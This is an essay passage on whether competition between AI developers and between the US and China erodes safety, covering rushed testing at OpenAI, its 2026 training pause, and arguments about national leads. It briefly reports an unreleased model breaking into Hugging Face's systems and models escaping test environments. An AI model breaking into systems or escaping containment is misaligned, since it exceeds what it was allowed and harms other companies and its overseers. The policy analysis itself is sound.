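American officials talk about AI as a race they are winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States is ahead of China and will stay ahead. It also quotes the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 recommended to Congress a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for action to speed up American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals.

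These statements come from a side that thinks it is ahead and wants to stay there, so Emery-Xu and colleagues' phrase about a rival's potential to "catch up" fits American officials in 2026 better than it fit Compton in 1942 or the Soviet biologists.

The Trump administration also uses the race as a reason to avoid regulation. It has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and Rendall and colleagues list it among the critics of regulation who cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Opposing regulation bears more directly on safety than calling for more spending does, because a regulation can require a precaution. But "regulatory barriers" could include anything from safety tests to building permits for data centres. To show that officials had accepted a hazard because of China, a historian would need evidence that they rejected a particular safety requirement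 for that reason.

The US government has not always acted as if keeping its lead came first. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that the United States is not consistently racing.

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist argues that safety and leadership go together (Lehane, 2026). He writes that a technical lead will matter little if people don't trust the technology enough to use it, and that the industry should slow down if it cannot otherwise meet certain safety standards. He also wants binding national rules for the few companies building the most capable systems. Such rules would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage than acting alone, because its main American competitors would have to follow them too.

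On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the president. According to Gan, each company agreed to monitor its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend), set up an internal team to check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop their models, so each company has as much to gain from getting ahead as before, although the audits might make the race less dangerous.

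### Shorter tests and hurried releases

Statements about an AI race are easier to find than cases in which a company dropped a precaution because of competition. The best-known allegations concern OpenAI. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

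If the insiders who spoke to the Post were right, OpenAI put performance ahead of safety. It had an obvious safer option, which was to move the launch date. It is less certain whether a rival influenced the decision. OpenAI launched a day before Google's annual developer conference and may have wanted to be first, but it did not give that reason.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut some testers' time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay competitive. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Both explanations could be true. Automation can replace some human testing without loss of safety, but one tester told the newspaper that testing had revealed some of an earlier model's dangerous abilities only after two months.

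A third case shows that a company can hurry without giving up safety. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it outscored OpenAI's best models on many tests. Two weeks later Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, and on 11 December OpenAI released GPT-5.2. Epoch AI scores the two models almost equally.

Newspapers reported that Altman's memo delayed work on advertising and other products so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI was giving up other business to go faster, as the Manhattan Project had spent extra money to save time. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, said the code red had helped with GPT-5.2 but was not the reason it came out that week. The memo is good evidence that a rival's advance made the company hurry, but it doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety test.

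Only the people inside these companies know which tests they would have run with more time. Most of them cannot speak freely, and those who do talk to reporters are often unhappy with their employer. OpenAI also has an interest in denying that it cut its testing short.

### OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in the summer of 2026, even though it had close rivals. Two events had made its work on safeguards more urgent. One of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early evidence also suggested that another unreleased model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to meet the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework.

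OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen the security of its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards, and much of the work on Astra remained suspended until it met new security rules.

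OpenAI wrote that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitored. This is a rare case of a developer putting a number on part of the tradeoff between safety and performance.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused part of its AI development over safety for the first time, and that its framework had committed it to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman said the company had always promised to act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". OpenAI did not mention a rival in its explanation.

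OpenAI's pause is evidence that a close rival does not always make a developer less careful. It is better evidence than a company's promises, because a company loses time when it stops work. But the pause lasted only two weeks, and in May Epoch AI had estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind. Companies might be much less willing to stop for long enough to lose their place.

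OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to stop. A model that breaks into other companies' systems can expose its developer to lawsuits and new laws, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of the whole industry after models escaped their test environments. A company has a strong reason to prevent accidents that would mainly harm itself, but race modelers worry most about a danger that would harm everyone, and the company would bear only part of that harm.

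Anthropic did not follow with a pause of its own. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said that its most capable models did not need one as long as it kept to the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios's account contains no evidence that Anthropic would have paused if OpenAI had been further behind, though a critic might suspect it of taking advantage of OpenAI's delay, because six months earlier it had dropped its promise to pause.

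The two companies faced much the same competition in 2026, but one withdrew its promise to pause, citing competition, while the other paused. Differences in what had just gone wrong and in what each had promised probably mattered at least as much as the capability gap between them.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people who worry about dangerous AI want the United States to extend its lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". In his view, if the United States were far enough ahead when AI began to improve itself quickly, it could use some of that lead to make AI safe, and it could negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength.

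This is what the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when both sides know that the gap is wide. How much a lead could reduce the risk depends on its length, and Gan's calibrated example gives a rough idea. In it, AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan's formulas imply that if developers paused at the start of this period and did only safety research, a three-month pause would lower that chance to about 66 per cent and a one-year pause to 40 per cent. Gan takes the 40 per cent figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it to set the model's parameters. At the common speed that lowers the chance to 6 per cent, the whole process would take 69 months.

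The numbers come from a scenario, not a forecast, but they suggest that a lead of the size measured in 2026 would add only a little safety and that a one-year lead would add much more. Supporters of extending the lead can reasonably cite this.

Several American companies hold the lead over China, and they are also racing one another. In Epoch AI's data, Google and Anthropic were closer to OpenAI than the Chinese company Moonshot was. If one American company spent three months on safety, another would probably overtake it before a Chinese company caught up. The companies could use the national lead for safety only by slowing down together. That would need a law or an agreement that limits speed, and the accord of September 2026 sets no such limit.

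A country would also have to want to use its lead for safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would, but Rendall and colleagues reply that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would do what its developers intend. History gives them some support, since American commanders did not wait for better winds before the Castle Bravo nuclear test, even though the United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons.

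Finally, a rival can erase a lead by stealing the technology. Rendall and colleagues cite the view that espionage, like that of Fuchs, could make any advantage short-lived. Protecting the files that contain a trained model therefore both improves safety and preserves the lead, and a company might do it for either reason. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose AI can automate its own research protect these files against even the strongest attackers not bound by credible safety rules. It adds that developers all bound by such rules would not need to treat one another as threats.

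### Whether racing for a lead provokes rivals

Rendall and colleagues argue that Americans could cause a race to superintelligence by trying to win one, because China may then feel that it has to compete. They think it is not clear that China is trying to get there first. It has not adopted the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and its public statements do not describe a race of this kind. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story that China is in such a race was created and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States.

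Belfield criticises the Manhattan Project scientists on similar grounds. AI companies also have a motive that most of those scientists lacked, because a race with China is a good argument against regulation and for government support. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. General Smirnov had a similar interest in the American biological weapons programme, which probably helped him defend his own budget after the Americans had ended theirs.

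The evidence about China is weaker than it may look. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. Chinese leaders could be racing in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after signing a treaty against them. Chinese companies were also only a few months behind in 2026. They could be close competitors for commercial reasons even if their government had no plan to reach superintelligence first.

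Both sides may find it hard to know who is ahead. AI systems are harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and American analysts overestimated even the Soviet missile force many times over. If each government thinks the other is about to gain a decisive advantage, both may cut corners, or one may even attack the other's data centres. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear-armed state would start a war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, but think it might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

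How much safety the two governments would give up also depends on enmity. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind. By the reasoning used earlier for Compton, an official who accepted a 10 per cent chance of disaster to avoid certain defeat would have an enmity of at least 0.1, more than 30,000 times the figure implied by Buck's account of Compton. The warning is a prediction about how officials might think, however, and none of the officials quoted here has named a risk of disaster that he would accept.

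Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States improve safety on its own and work with China on safety research. Joint research would make it more likely that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to control it, and it could work without the intrusive inspections that a ban would require. They expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, so they think neither a lead nor a ban would last forever.

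Beria's response to Truman's announcement about the hydrogen bomb is the best historical evidence that racing provokes a rival, although Sakharov, who worked in the Soviet programme, doubted that American restraint would have helped. Neither Rendall and colleagues nor Aschenbrenner have comparable testimony from inside the Chinese government.
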